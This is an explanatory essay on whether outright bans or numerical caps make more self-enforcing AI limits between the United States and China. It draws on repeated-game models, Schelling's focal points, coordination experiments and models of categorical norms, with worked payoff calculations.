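# Focal points and bright-line thresholds as foundations of self-enforcing AI limits

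## What makes a limit between rival states self-enforcing?

A limit is self-enforcing when each side keeps it because the other's response to a breach would leave the violator worse off. Great powers that agree to hold back from a weapon or technology have to rely on such limits because no higher authority can make them comply. Some governments and researchers now want limits on artificial intelligence (AI), and the form of those limits matters. A qualitative limit covers a kind of thing or act, such as "no poison gas", while a quantitative limit covers an amount, such as "no more than 1,000 warheads each". An old suggestion, associated mainly with the economist Thomas Schelling, is that rivals find simple qualitative limits easier to keep.

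The United States and China are the two main rivals in AI. In September 2026, their presidents, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, agreed to open a dialogue on AI and a channel for serious incidents. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would warrant using the channel. The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

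### Agreements without an enforcer

If a company breaks a contract, a court can order it to pay and enforce the order. No comparable body exists for the United States and China. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions, but both countries can veto them. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, by which they mean "the absence of an international sovereign" (*International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs*), not disorder. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) asked what allows states to bind themselves to mutually beneficial conduct if no central authority guarantees that they keep their agreements.

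*Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion* (Stephan) contrasts coercion by a third party with self-enforcement, in which the parties do any punishing themselves. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) gives the example of two states that might leave each other's spy satellites alone because each expects the other to retaliate in kind. This is reciprocal restraint, in which each state holds back on condition that its rival does too. A few agreements hardly need the threat of retaliation. Airlines and governments follow common air traffic rules because a pilot who ignores them gains nothing. Arms limits are harder to sustain because each side would do best if it alone broke the limit.

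### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists model that temptation as the prisoner's dilemma. Two states, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the states play once, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing gets a state 5 instead of 3 if the other keeps to the limit, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. So both race and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had kept to the limit.

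Things change if they expect to meet again. Suppose that they follow a rule known as grim trigger: each holds back until either one races, and from then on both race for ever. Write *w* for the weight that a government gives to the next round compared with the present one, so that a payoff of 1 counts as *w* if it comes next round, as *w*² if it comes the round after, and so on. A government that cares little about the future has a low *w*, and so does one that doubts there will be a next round. Holding back for ever is worth

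3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3 / (1 − *w*).

Racing now brings 5 at once and 1 in every later round, which is worth

5 + *w* + *w*² + … = 5 + *w* / (1 − *w*).

Holding back is at least as good as racing when the first sum is no smaller than the second, and that simplifies to

*w* ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is what a state gains in the round when it cheats, and the denominator is how far its payoff falls once the rival responds. The threat to respond is believable because a state whose rival races gets 1 if it races too and 0 if it holds back.

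The figure of 0.5 is a minimum because it assumes grim trigger, and no reply could be harsher, since a state that races can always secure at least 1. Governments rarely end all cooperation on a subject over a single violation. If both sides raced for two rounds after a breach and then returned to restraint, *w* would have to reach about 0.62. If they raced for only one round, no *w* below 1 would be enough. Fearon also uses grim trigger, for convenience, and reports that no substantive result in the model depends critically on it, so the direction of the argument holds under a milder rule even where the numbers change.

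The calculation so far assumes that each state notices a breach at once. If a state can race in secret for four rounds before its rival reacts, it collects 5 four times, and the condition becomes *w*⁴ ≥ 0.5, or *w* ≥ 0.84. Fearon calls this delay the detection lag. A shorter lag makes a limit easier to keep, as do a smaller gain from cheating and greater losses from a breakdown. Verification, or checking whether the other party is complying, therefore matters because it can shorten the lag. For example, inspectors might count the chips in a rival's data centres.

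There is a weakness in applying this game to AI, which is that it always supplies a next round much like the last. A state that gained a large enough lead might leave its rival with no useful reply. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in frontier AI development with this possibility built in: if one country advances in secret and the other finds out too late, the advantage is final. Gan's illustrative payoffs are 3.2 for an unanswered secret advance, 2.5 for mutual restraint, 1.0 for a race and 0.6 for waiting while the rival advances. A country that cheats and is found out in time falls back to the 1.0 of the race. Cheating therefore stops paying once the chance of timely discovery reaches

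(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 0.32.

This is the same fraction as before, with the chance of discovery in place of the weight on the future. Inspectors need not catch everything, but at this threshold a country that cheated would still succeed about 68 per cent of the time. The time available for a reply also shrinks, because both countries go on accumulating chips during the pause. In Gan's example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up if it began cheating at the start of the pause, but under six months if it began two years later. Gan acknowledges that no evidence establishes the payoffs, so the structure of the result deserves more trust than the dates.

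*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that verification makes it harder for a defector from an AI agreement to build a large lead, and so lowers the expected value of defecting. This is its reply to critics who say the temptation to defect would be too great for such agreements to last. The argument depends on verification that works. For claims about the properties of AI systems themselves, *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) lists several open technical problems that researchers would have to solve before countries could demonstrate compliance to each other.

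### Too many limits could hold

Even with good verification and patient governments, the repeated game shows only that two states could keep a limit, not which limit they would keep. Suppose that possible limits divide a total benefit of 6 per round in different ways, while cheating still yields 5 and a race still yields 1. A side that receives *v* per round under a limit will keep it when *w* ≥ (5 − *v*) / 4. If *w* is exactly 0.5, both sides will keep only the even split of 3 and 3. If *w* is 0.8, they will keep any division that gives each side at least 1.8, and there are infinitely many of these.

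This is a small case of a general result, the folk theorem. The version in Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham's *A Folk Theorem for Discounted Repeated Games* starts from an equilibrium of the single round, a set of choices from which no player gains by departing alone. Here, that equilibrium is mutual racing. Any outcome that every player prefers to mutual racing can become a lasting pattern if the players give the future enough weight. Benoît and Krishna (1996) survey results of this type and describe the set of possible outcomes as "essentially unrestricted". The set also includes permanent racing, so patience does not guarantee restraint.

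It follows that states have to settle on a limit before they can enforce it, and they will usually disagree about which is best. Fearon models this stage as a contest of endurance. Two deals are available, each side prefers a different one, and both pay for every year without agreement until one gives way. Let *x* and *y* be the shares of the benefit that one state would get under its better and its worse deal, *c*₁ and *c*₂ the yearly costs to the two sides of having no deal, and *r* the rate at which they discount the future. If nobody concedes at the outset, the expected delay is

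(*x* − *y*) / (*r* [1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)]).

With shares of 0.6 and 0.4 and a cost of 0.5 to each side, the expected delay is a little over two years at a discount rate of 5 per cent a year and about eleven years at 1 per cent. Patience therefore helps states keep a limit but can also prevent them from agreeing on one, because a better deal is worth more to a state that expects to live with it for a long time. Fearon suggests that this fits the early Cold War arms competition better than the older view that a longer future simply makes cooperation more likely.

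A focal point could shorten the contest. It is an outcome that people converge on because it stands out and each expects the other to notice it. Two friends who lose each other in a railway station may both go to the big clock. The idea came from Schelling's experiments with puzzles like this one. If one possible limit stands out from nearby ones in the same way, each government has some reason to expect the other to stop there, and less reason to hold out for a slightly better limit.

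The sides must also agree on what counts as a breach. In the table above, a state either holds back or races, so a breach is obvious. Fearon observes that in real agreements, events the drafters did not foresee can make it unclear what would count as reneging. Under grim trigger, restraint can then collapse even though neither government meant to cheat. One government does something it believes the agreement allows, the other takes it for a violation and retaliates, and the first sees the retaliation as an unprovoked breach and retaliates in turn.

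Common knowledge of where the limit lies prevents this. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If two governments learn only from their own spies that both have stopped testing a missile, each knows the fact without knowing whether the other does. A joint public announcement would make it common knowledge. A bright line is a limit so clear that both sides can tell, and know the other can tell, whether anyone has crossed it. A river between two armies is an example, since soldiers on either bank can see a patrol wade across.

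A limit can be a focal point without being a bright line. For example, a treaty might cap training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train an AI model, at 10²⁶ operations per training run. That number is round, so it stands out from 1.3 × 10²⁶, though 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ are just as round. But a rival cannot see from outside a data centre how many operations the machines inside have performed, so without verification it would have to guess whether a run had exceeded the cap.

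### The case for simple bans, and the main doubt

Rivals appear to keep simple qualitative limits more easily than quantitative ones, because qualitative limits are easier to agree on and breaches of them are harder to dispute. A total ban has no close alternative, whereas for almost any numerical limit there is another nearly as good, and a side that wants a little more can always propose it. A single confirmed gas attack breaks a ban on gas, and nobody has to count shells to prove it. If this is right, governments that want to restrain AI should look first for something to forbid outright, and bargain over amounts only where they cannot find it.

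The history of arms control is an imperfect test of what makes a limit self-enforcing. Fearon's model implies that states have no incentive to negotiate seriously over a limit they expect to be unenforceable, so the treaties on record come disproportionately from cases where enforcement already looked feasible. If bans turn out to have lasted longer than numerical ceilings, that may be because governments chose to ban weapons they could easily do without.

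States have broken simple bans too, which is the strongest reason to doubt the claim. Iraq used poison gas against Iran in the 1980s although it had joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which forbids the use of such gas in war. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 convention that outlaws those weapons. The Soviet case is more troubling for the theory because everyone understood that the convention banned such a programme, yet the clear rule did not help other states detect it sooner. They could not retaliate against a breach they had not found.

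## How do focal points help rivals settle on a limit?

Focal points help when two governments could each live with any of several limits but must choose the same one. Inspection matters later, in helping them keep the limit they have accepted. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, began with people who want the same thing but cannot talk, then extended the analysis to armies trying to keep a war limited.

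### Coordination without talking

When two friends lose each other in a railway station, neither can simply predict where the other will go, because the other is trying to make the same prediction. Schelling tried such puzzles on what he called an "unscientific sample", with about 40 answers to most questions. When people had to pick the same side of a coin as a partner, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. When they had to divide $100 into the same two piles as a partner, 36 out of 41 divided it evenly. When they had to meet someone in New York City with no agreed place or time, most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling noted that his respondents lived in New Haven, Connecticut, which may explain the choice of station.

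To work as a focal point, an option had to be unique as well as conspicuous. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads each picked a different one.

### When each side prefers a different outcome

Schelling then gave the players conflicting interests but still did not let them communicate, a situation he called tacit bargaining. In one game, A would get $3 and B $2 if both chose heads, and the amounts would be reversed if both chose tails. If their choices differed, neither would get anything. Sixteen of 22 people in A's position chose heads, and so did 15 of 22 in B's, even though B would get more if both chose tails.

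The chance that a random A and a random B would match is the chance that both choose heads plus the chance that both choose tails:

(16/22 × 15/22) + (6/22 × 7/22) ≈ 0.58.

This is better than tossing coins, which would produce a match half the time and an average of $1.25 per game for each player. But A gets almost all of the gain, averaging about $1.66 per game at these rates while B averages about $1.25. Heads was still B's better choice, because against these opponents it was worth $1.45 on average and tails only $0.82.

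Another puzzle was closer to an arms limit. Two commanders on a map each wanted to occupy as much land as possible without a fight. Each had to order troops to a line without knowing the other's orders, and the troops would clash if the two lines overlapped or left a noticeable gap. The map had several roads but only one river. Fourteen of 22 people on one side and 14 of 23 on the other drew their line along the river. Schelling reported that the other 15 people (his totals imply 17) drew 14 different lines. The river was therefore by far the best choice, but it was still risky, since a random pair would both have chosen it only about 39 per cent of the time.

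### "If not here, where?"

It is less obvious why focal points should affect negotiators who can talk, since they do not have to guess where the other will stop. Schelling's answer starts from the fact that most negotiations have a range of deals that both sides prefer to no deal. Within that range, either side could be pushed to concede a little more, and both know it. Talks end only when each side expects the other to concede no further, and the merits of the deals do not determine where that happens.

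A conspicuous outcome can give rivals a reason to stop at a particular limit. If a negotiator who has been demanding 60 per cent comes down to 50, equal division provides that reason, and anyone who asks for a further concession has to answer the question "If not here, where?" A negotiator who comes down to 49 has no such reason to stop, since whatever justified giving up the fiftieth point would also justify giving up the forty-ninth. The other side will therefore expect further retreat and hold out for more. Similarly, an army that falls back to a river can expect its enemy to believe it will make a stand there, but not if it falls back half a mile beyond the river.

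Schelling thought focal points could be numbers, like the 50 per cent in this example. He observed that bargainers are drawn to round numbers, equal shares, precedents and the status quo. After long argument over how to fund UNRRA, the United Nations relief agency of the 1940s, countries settled on a contribution of 1 per cent of gross national product each. Several oil-royalty agreements in the Middle East set equal shares within a few years of the Second World War, once a precedent existed. The theory therefore predicts trouble for numerical limits that nothing distinguishes from their neighbours, such as 49 per cent, but not for all numerical limits.

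One weakness of numerical focal points is that they depend on how the parties describe the problem. In another of Schelling's puzzles, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to divide a tax of $25 without talking. Most proposed $10 and $15, in proportion to income. When he added details of family size and spending habits, most proposed an equal split. A negotiator can exploit this by introducing a favourable comparison, or by adding so many that none stands out.

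Equality can have more than one meaning. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, a review by Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), describes an experiment by Roth and Malouf (1979) in which pairs bargained over 100 points. Each point gave a player a 1 per cent chance of winning their own prize, and the two prizes could differ in value. Pairs often divided the points equally when each player knew only their own prize, but when both players knew both prizes, they often equalised expected winnings instead. With prizes of $20 and $5, that would mean 20 points for the player with the $20 prize and 80 for the other. Two states could likewise disagree about whether equality meant equal numbers of missiles or equal ability to destroy targets, though zero missiles each would satisfy both definitions.

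### Limits in war

Schelling concluded that tacit agreements to limit war need terms that differ from the alternatives in kind and not just in degree. He also thought the parties must be ready to accept the limit that the situation offers, even if it favours one of them, because it may be the only one on which their expectations can converge.

Schelling's main example was poison gas, which the armies of the Second World War largely kept off the battlefield. They could have adopted other rules, such as gas only against soldiers, gas only in defence, or no gas without warning, and some of these might have been fairer to both sides. But enemies who could not negotiate had no way to settle how much gas to allow, where, and in what circumstances, and a rule of "no gas" avoided those questions. Schelling added that a failed first attempt at a limit might have ruined the chance of reaching any.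 Fear of retaliation may explain why governments held back from gas, but not why they held back completely, which Schelling's argument addresses.

Schelling's other main case was the Korean War of 1950 to 1953. The sea surrounded most of the battlefield, and a river marked the principal northern border. Schelling thought that the 38th parallel, the pre-war boundary between North and South, had been a powerful focus for a stalemate. The main alternative was the peninsula's narrow "waist", where either army could have stopped without seeming bound to go further. The United States also refrained from using nuclear weapons, a limit he thought much easier to recognise than any cap on their size. He saw the same pattern in Indochina, where the United States gave the French equipment but no troops. A government can show that it is sending no soldiers, but if it sends a few, it cannot easily show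 that it will send no more.

The Korean War is weaker evidence for focal points than it first looks. North Korean troops crossed the 38th parallel in June 1950, and United Nations and Chinese forces each crossed it later, before the front settled nearby in 1951. So the parallel did not stop an army that expected to win, although it may have helped to define a settlement once neither side could win without heavy losses. Hindsight is also a problem, because a historian who knows where a war stopped can usually find something conspicuous about the place. For a fair test, researchers have to identify the focal point first and then see whether people choose it.

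### Laboratory tests

Economists have run many such tests, in which people are paid according to whether their choices match. In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) developed a method for separating what people like from what they expect others to choose. Participants first pick any item from a list, then guess what somebody else picked. Their companion paper, *Focal Points in Pure Coordination Games* (1994), used games whose possible solutions differed only in their labels, so players had nothing else to guide them. Isoni and colleagues report that later experiments widely replicated Schelling's result for people with identical interests.

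Conflicting interests are harder for focal points to overcome. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, asked pairs to choose between options labelled X and Y without communicating. The researchers expected X to stand out. In one version, each player received $5 if they matched on either option. In the other versions, matching paid one player $5 and their partner slightly or substantially more, with X favouring one player and Y the other.

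| Payoffs to the two players for matching | Share choosing X | Chance that a random pair matches |
|---|---|---|
| $5 and $5 | 76% | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 52% | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 48% | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 48% | 47% |

A difference of ten cents was enough to make the players match less often than if they had tossed coins, because most players on each side chose the option that favoured the other. When the difference was $1 or $5, they still often failed to match, but this time because most chose the option that favoured themselves.

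Parravano and Poulsen (2015) tested whether higher stakes help players coordinate by dividing payoffs like these by ten or tripling them. Higher stakes improved coordination when the payoffs were equal but made no difference when they were unequal. Even the tripled sums were small, so the result may not carry over to governments that fear a war, but it is evidence against the idea that danger alone will lead rivals to settle on an obvious line.

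Making one option more conspicuous helps people coordinate to some extent. In *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points*, Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng (2022) had 210 people choose slices of a pie on a screen. One slice was red and the rest were white, and a pair earned money only if both chose the same slice. The researchers made the red slice stand out more by raising the number of slices from two to eleven. When all matches paid both players equally, this raised the chance that a random pair would match from 58 to 85 per cent. In the most unequal game, red paid 15 to one player and 6 to the other, and one white slice reversed those payoffs. The chance of a match in that game rose only from 49 to 57 per cent. In a second experiment, where each person saw pies of every size, people chose red more often in almost every game. The researchers think players who learned to use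 the red slice on the large pies then used it on the small ones. Similarly, rivals who have already kept one conspicuous limit might find the next one easier to recognise.

There is also evidence that people can see which option is different and still not choose it. In *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024) asked players to match each other's choice from two little-known American presidents, James Buchanan and Franklin Pierce, and the Chinese city of Tianjin. Sixty-four per cent chose Tianjin, the odd one out. When the options were Abraham Lincoln, George Washington and Shanghai, only 38 per cent chose Shanghai, and players matched no more often than chance. Yet 92 per cent of a separate group chose Shanghai when told to look for the odd one out. The famous names seem to have distracted players from a solution they were able to find.

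This finding qualifies the argument for total bans. "None" differs in kind from every positive amount, as Tianjin differs from the two presidents. But if several numbers are already well known, such as an existing treaty ceiling or a threshold in domestic law, governments that cannot talk may each guess one of those instead of "none". Schelling's "no gas" example avoided this problem because no particular amount of gas was well known.

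What seems obvious may also vary between countries. Gneezy and Rottenstreich discuss an earlier study by Bardsley and co-authors, in which Dutch players chose from four capital cities and Mannheim, and 44 per cent picked Mannheim, the only non-capital. English players chose from four capitals and Calais, and 61 per cent picked Paris. The lists differed, so nationality may not explain the different choices. Whatever the cause, a rule for choosing works only if both players use it. *A notion of prominence for games* (2021) links a word's prominence to how often it appears in large collections of text, which would make some focal points hard to share across languages. A total ban needs less shared culture than most focal points, since "none" means much the same everywhere.

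### Lines that favour one side

In the games just described, players usually had to choose the same object without talking. Real bargainers normally make claims on something of value, which seems to make agreement easier. In *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013) had pairs claim valuable objects without communicating. Cues with no effect on the payoffs, such as which player an object lay closer to, served as powerful focal points. Conflict of interest still reduced agreement, though by less than in the X and Y games. Hiding the rival's payoffs did not remove this problem. In *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* (2019), the same team found that players still let their own payoffs influence their choices, although this could not help them coordinate.

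In a later experiment by the same researchers, *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2014), pairs of players had 90 seconds to negotiate how to divide discs of different values on a shared screen. Each player had a base on the screen and could claim or release discs at any time. If both still claimed the same disc at the end, neither got anything. Schelling had argued that focal points should still matter in negotiations with a deadline, because at the last moment each side must act without hearing a reply. If both sides know where they would settle at that moment, neither will accept less beforehand.

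The results support part of this. Most pairs agreed on the most equal division that left no money unclaimed, even when the positions of the discs suggested a different one. Position mattered when no equal division was available. With discs worth £6 and £5, for example, one player had to take the smaller disc, and the layout often influenced who did. When people can talk, equality tends to narrow the options, and other focal points help them choose among those that remain.

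A 1992 card experiment, also in Isoni, Sugden and Zheng's review, shows that equality can outweigh a stronger position. Two players held four aces between them, which were worth £10 together and nothing apart. Without talking, each player named a sum, and they received their claims if these added up to no more than £10 and nothing otherwise. Among players with three aces, 52 per cent asked for £5, almost a quarter asked for £6, and only 12 per cent asked for £7.50, the amount proportionate to their cards. Among players with one ace, 48 per cent asked for £5 and 33 per cent for £2.50. Many pairs would have agreed on equal shares, but a pair who asked for £6 and £5 would have left with nothing.

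These results cast doubt on Schelling's second conclusion, that a disadvantaged party will accept a conspicuous line because the alternative is no line. People sometimes accept such a line, but much less reliably than one that affects both sides equally. A limit based on the status quo, such as a freeze on existing weapons or computer chips, is easy to identify, but it preserves the lead of whoever is ahead, and the other side can propose equal totals, which are just as conspicuous. Rivals are more likely to accept a ban if it requires them to give up about the same amount, or if the side that gains from it offers something in return.

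Talking can help rivals coordinate even when one gains much more than the other, and only one of them may need to talk. Schelling imagined two parachutists who have to find each other after their plane fails. Before it fails, one remarks that if he ever had to meet somebody down there, he would head for the highest hill. The other will probably go there, even if he hates climbing, because it is the only proposal both have heard. Isoni and colleagues describe a game by Cooper and co-authors (1993) that supports this. Matching choices paid one player 600 points and the other 200, and each player preferred a different match. Pairs reached the first player's preferred outcome 19 per cent of the time without communication, and 96 per cent of the time when the first player could send a non-binding message. A government might therefore establish a focal point by announcing the limit it intends to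 observe, even if its rival refuses to negotiate. However, the rival can announce a different limit, whereas the second player in that game could not send a message.

### Schelling and the politics of limits

Historians have recently questioned how much of Schelling's advice governments should follow. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin, 2026) is mainly about nuclear stability, but it describes an episode that also bears on focal points. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Schelling sent President Kennedy a memo on how the United States might use nuclear weapons. He recommended using them to send messages about risk and resolve, with the destruction of targets incidental. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, later objected that if one side used three weapons, the other might use six and the first would reply with twelve, until somebody decided to strike with everything.

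Nitze's objection resembles Schelling's own argument about retreating from 50 per cent to 49. An enemy who sees three explosions cannot infer from that number that there will not be a fourth. *The Strategy of Conflict* had already concluded that no limit on the size or targets of nuclear weapons was as obvious as not using them at all, so the memo relied on the kind of limit that the book had found least reliable.

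More broadly, Gavin argues that strategists of Schelling's generation gave too much weight to military technology and too little to what states wanted. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* traces the end of the Berlin crisis to political bargains in 1963, under which the United States would keep West Germany from acquiring its own nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union would drop its demands on West Berlin. A focal point could not have produced a settlement while either government still expected to do better without one. But it may have helped shape the terms, since West Germany was limited to zero nuclear weapons of its own rather than a small number.

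## Why might a ban on a kind of thing hold better than a cap on an amount?

A ban may hold better because a government that sees it broken can be fairly sure that other governments have seen the same thing and will respond too. When a state goes slightly over a numerical cap, governments can't be sure that others measured it the same way. *Why norms are categorical* (Hoffman, Yoeli and colleagues, 2018) models this idea using countries that want to punish a violator only if others join them. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2026) models a related problem, in which violators can offer plausible excuses. The first model favours bans over most caps, but it implies that a cap can work if everyone relies on the same published measurement. The second favours rules without exceptions, which can be bans or caps.

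### Two witnesses and a numerical limit

Hoffman and colleagues imagine a norm that other countries should sanction any government that kills more than 1 per cent of its civilians. The United States and France each estimate the death toll in Syria, then decide separately whether to impose sanctions. Each wants to make the same choice as the other. The table gives one country's payoffs from the paper's example.

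| | The other sanctions | The other abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **Sanction** | *a* = 4 | *b* = 0 |
| **Abstain** | *c* = 2 | *d* = 4 |

If the other country sanctions with probability *r*, sanctioning is worth *ra* + (1 − *r*)*b* and abstaining is worth *rc* + (1 − *r*)*d*. Sanctioning is better when *r* is greater than

*p* = (*d* − *b*) / (*a* − *c* + *d* − *b*) = 4 / 6 ≈ 0.67.

This is the risk threshold, the confidence a country needs in the other's support before it will act.

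Now suppose each country's estimate can be wrong by up to a fixed margin in either direction, and the American estimate falls exactly on the cut-off. The French estimate is as likely to be below it as above it, so the United States gives France a 50 per cent chance of imposing sanctions. Sanctioning is then worth 2 on average and abstaining is worth 3, so the United States abstains even though the norm requires sanctions.

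If the cut-off is 1,000 deaths and estimates can be wrong by up to 100, a country becomes 67 per cent confident of the other's support only when its own estimate reaches about 1,037. France and the United States can each work this out about the other, so the effective cut-off becomes 1,037. But an estimate of 1,037 now gives only an even chance that the other will act, so both wait for an estimate of about 1,073, and so on until no death toll would bring sanctions. If *p* were below 0.5, the same reasoning would push the cut-off down until the countries punished everything. The cut-off stays in place only if *p* is exactly 0.5.

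Real governments may not reason through so many steps. With estimates accurate to within 10 deaths, each step would move the cut-off by fewer than four deaths, so a government that thought only a few steps ahead would still enforce something close to the original limit. Hoffman and colleagues respond with computer simulations in which players don't need to reason. Strategies that earned more became more common, and a few players switched to random cut-offs. The populations ended up either always sanctioning or never sanctioning. But this kind of learning takes many breaches, and great powers may see only a few.

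### A yes-or-no signal

Suppose instead that the norm is to sanction any government that uses chemical weapons. The two countries send separate teams to look for chemical residue, and each team either finds it or does not. Let *q* be the chance that the government used chemical weapons and *e* the chance that a team gets the answer wrong. If the American team finds residue, the chance that the French team has found it too is

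[*q*(1 − *e*)² + (1 − *q*)*e*²] / [*q*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *q*)*e*].

With *q* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.05, this is 0.79, above the 0.67 the United States needs, so it imposes sanctions. If its team finds nothing, the chance that the French team has found something is 0.06, so it abstains. Each country follows the norm for any risk threshold between 0.06 and 0.79. The cut-off caused trouble because an estimate could fall just above it, which can't happen when a team can report only "residue" or "no residue".

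The ban still needs good evidence. The same formula shows what happens when the numbers change.

| Chance of a breach | Error rate of each team | Chance that the other team found it too | Does the ban hold if *p* = 0.67? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 79% | Yes |
| 20% | 10% | 65% | No |
| 2% | 5% | 30% | No |
| 2% | 0.5% | 80% | Yes |

When breaches are rare, most reports of one are false alarms, and a country that receives a report has little reason to think that the other country received one too. A ban that states almost always respect therefore needs more reliable evidence than one they often break. This assumes that the two countries' teams make mistakes independently. If the same misleading sample fooled both teams, their reports would agree.

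### Limits that come in steps

Many quantities that governments might limit come in whole units, so they fall between a yes-or-no question and a continuous scale. Hoffman and colleagues consider a violation with ten possible levels and estimates that can be wrong by one level. A country whose estimate is just above the cut-off then sees a 67 per cent chance that the other country's estimate is also above it, while a country just below sees a 33 per cent chance. The cut-off holds for any *p* between 0.33 and 0.67. With 20 levels and errors of up to two levels, the range narrows to between 0.4 and 0.6.

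In general, if estimates can be wrong by up to *k* steps, *p* must lie within

1 / (2[2*k* + 1])

of 0.5. Yoeli, Dalkiran and colleagues, in *The Emergence of Categorical Norms*, a later version of the work, give a range twice as wide, but the narrower one follows from their assumptions and matches the 2018 figures. If errors can reach 50 steps, *p* has to be between about 0.495 and 0.505, which would happen only by luck. If both countries can count exactly, *k* is zero and any *p* between 0 and 1 will do.

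So the number of steps matters less than how many steps a measurement error can span. A cap on aircraft carriers would work much like a ban, because nobody miscounts them, while a cap on rifles would be about as hard to enforce as a limit on civilian deaths. Some bans would also work like caps. If a banned chemical occurs naturally at low levels, inspectors looking for any trace of it will get readings close to the background level, and two countries may disagree about whether a reading shows a violation.

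### When a numerical cut-off can hold

The result has exceptions besides exact measurement. Countries can enforce a cut-off if they commit in advance to acting on their own estimates, or if they benefit from punishing violations regardless of what anyone else does. Hoffman and colleagues use the second exception to explain why domestic law has so many numerical limits. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency can sue a company whose pollution exceeds a threshold without first guessing whether another agency will sue too.

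A cut-off can also hold if the size of the breach changes the payoff from punishing it, but only at one level. This result comes from the theory of global games, which economists developed to study events such as bank runs. Each depositor wants to withdraw money if enough others will, and the bank's health also affects the decision. If depositors could observe the bank's health exactly, either a run or calm would be possible within some range. If each observes it with a small private error, only one cut-off remains. Hoffman and colleagues based their model on this theory but removed the direct effect of the underlying quantity on payoffs, and that cut-off disappeared too.

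Restoring that effect shows where the cut-off would settle. Suppose a country gains an extra *m* from punishing, whether or not the other joins in, and that *m* grows with the number of deaths. With the payoffs above, the risk threshold becomes (4 − *m*)/6, which equals 0.5 when *m* = 1. If *m* reaches 1 at 1,400 deaths, countries with fairly accurate estimates will start punishing at around 1,400, even if their treaty sets the limit at 1,000. Similarly, governments might respond to a breach of an AI compute cap only at the level where they began to feel threatened, regardless of where negotiators had set the cap.

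The cut-off can end up somewhere even less useful. If the sizes of breaches follow a bell curve, only one cut-off is possible. With *p* = 0.67 and errors typically a fifth as large as the spread of breaches, the later paper's formula puts it about three standard deviations below the average breach, so countries would punish nearly every breach. In the simulations, even that cut-off did not last once strategies began to change.

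### One published measurement

The most useful exception for arms control is a cap based on a measurement that everyone can see. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that the United States and France could enforce a limit on civilian deaths if they could commit to reviewing all their estimates together at the United Nations. They also imagine a norm that Harvard students wear flip-flops only when the large digital thermometer over Harvard Square shows at least 95 degrees Fahrenheit.

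The thermometer works because it makes the reading common knowledge. A student who sees it reach 95 knows that the others can see 95 too. In the earlier example, a country's confidence in the other's support was about 50 per cent on either side of the cut-off. Here, a student's confidence in the others' support jumps from zero to 100 per cent when the display changes from 94 to 95, so the norm can hold whatever the value of *p*. It would hold even if the thermometer read three degrees too high, because students only need to agree on the reading, not know the true temperature.

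More precise private measurements do not remove a government's doubt about what others have measured. Suppose that two governments can each measure the same training run by a rival to within 0.1 per cent but keep their results secret. A government whose figure falls exactly on the cap must still allow an even chance that the other's figure is below it. That doubt would disappear if both relied on one public meter, even one with an error of 5 per cent. A treaty with a numerical cap should therefore define a breach as a published reading above the limit and specify whose reading counts. Nuclear arms treaties have similarly set how many warheads to count for each type of missile.

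Governments would still have private estimates from satellites and spies. In the model, these estimates stop mattering once a meter's reading is public, because each country cares only about what the other will do, and both have seen the same number. Real governments also care whether the breach happened. One that thinks the meter is wrong may refuse to give up a valuable agreement over its reading, and an ally of the accused country has a reason to say the meter is wrong. A meter also measures only the computers connected to it, so publishing its readings can settle disputes about declared activity but cannot detect a secret data centre.

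### Do people punish by kind?

Yoeli and colleagues tested the theory in two experiments. In one, 501 people in the United States and Canada read five short stories, four about a violation and one about a good deed. Each story had a version without the act and ten versions in which the act increased in size. One story described a government whose police executed between one and ten peaceful protest leaders. The first execution made people see the response to the protests as much more of a human rights violation (a regression coefficient of 1.30), while each further execution made no difference (−0.00). The pattern was the same when the researchers asked whether allied countries should denounce the government (1.48 and 0.01). People also thought that a denunciation would make future killings less likely, by about the same amount however many people had died.

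Another story described the invasion of an island with between 1,000 and 10,000 inhabitants. Readers thought the attack equally wrong whatever the population, but they were somewhat more in favor of the victim defending a more populous island. The difference between the smallest and largest populations was about a third as large as the effect of the invasion itself. Hoffman and colleagues had used wars over small territories, such as the Falkland Islands, as an example of a norm that ignores size. However, their model gives less reason to ignore size when a country can act without waiting for anyone else, as the invaded country in the story could.

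These answers are weak evidence for the model because each reader saw only one version of each story. Someone who reads about four executions, with nothing to compare them to, may ignore the number for reasons unrelated to coordinating a punishment.

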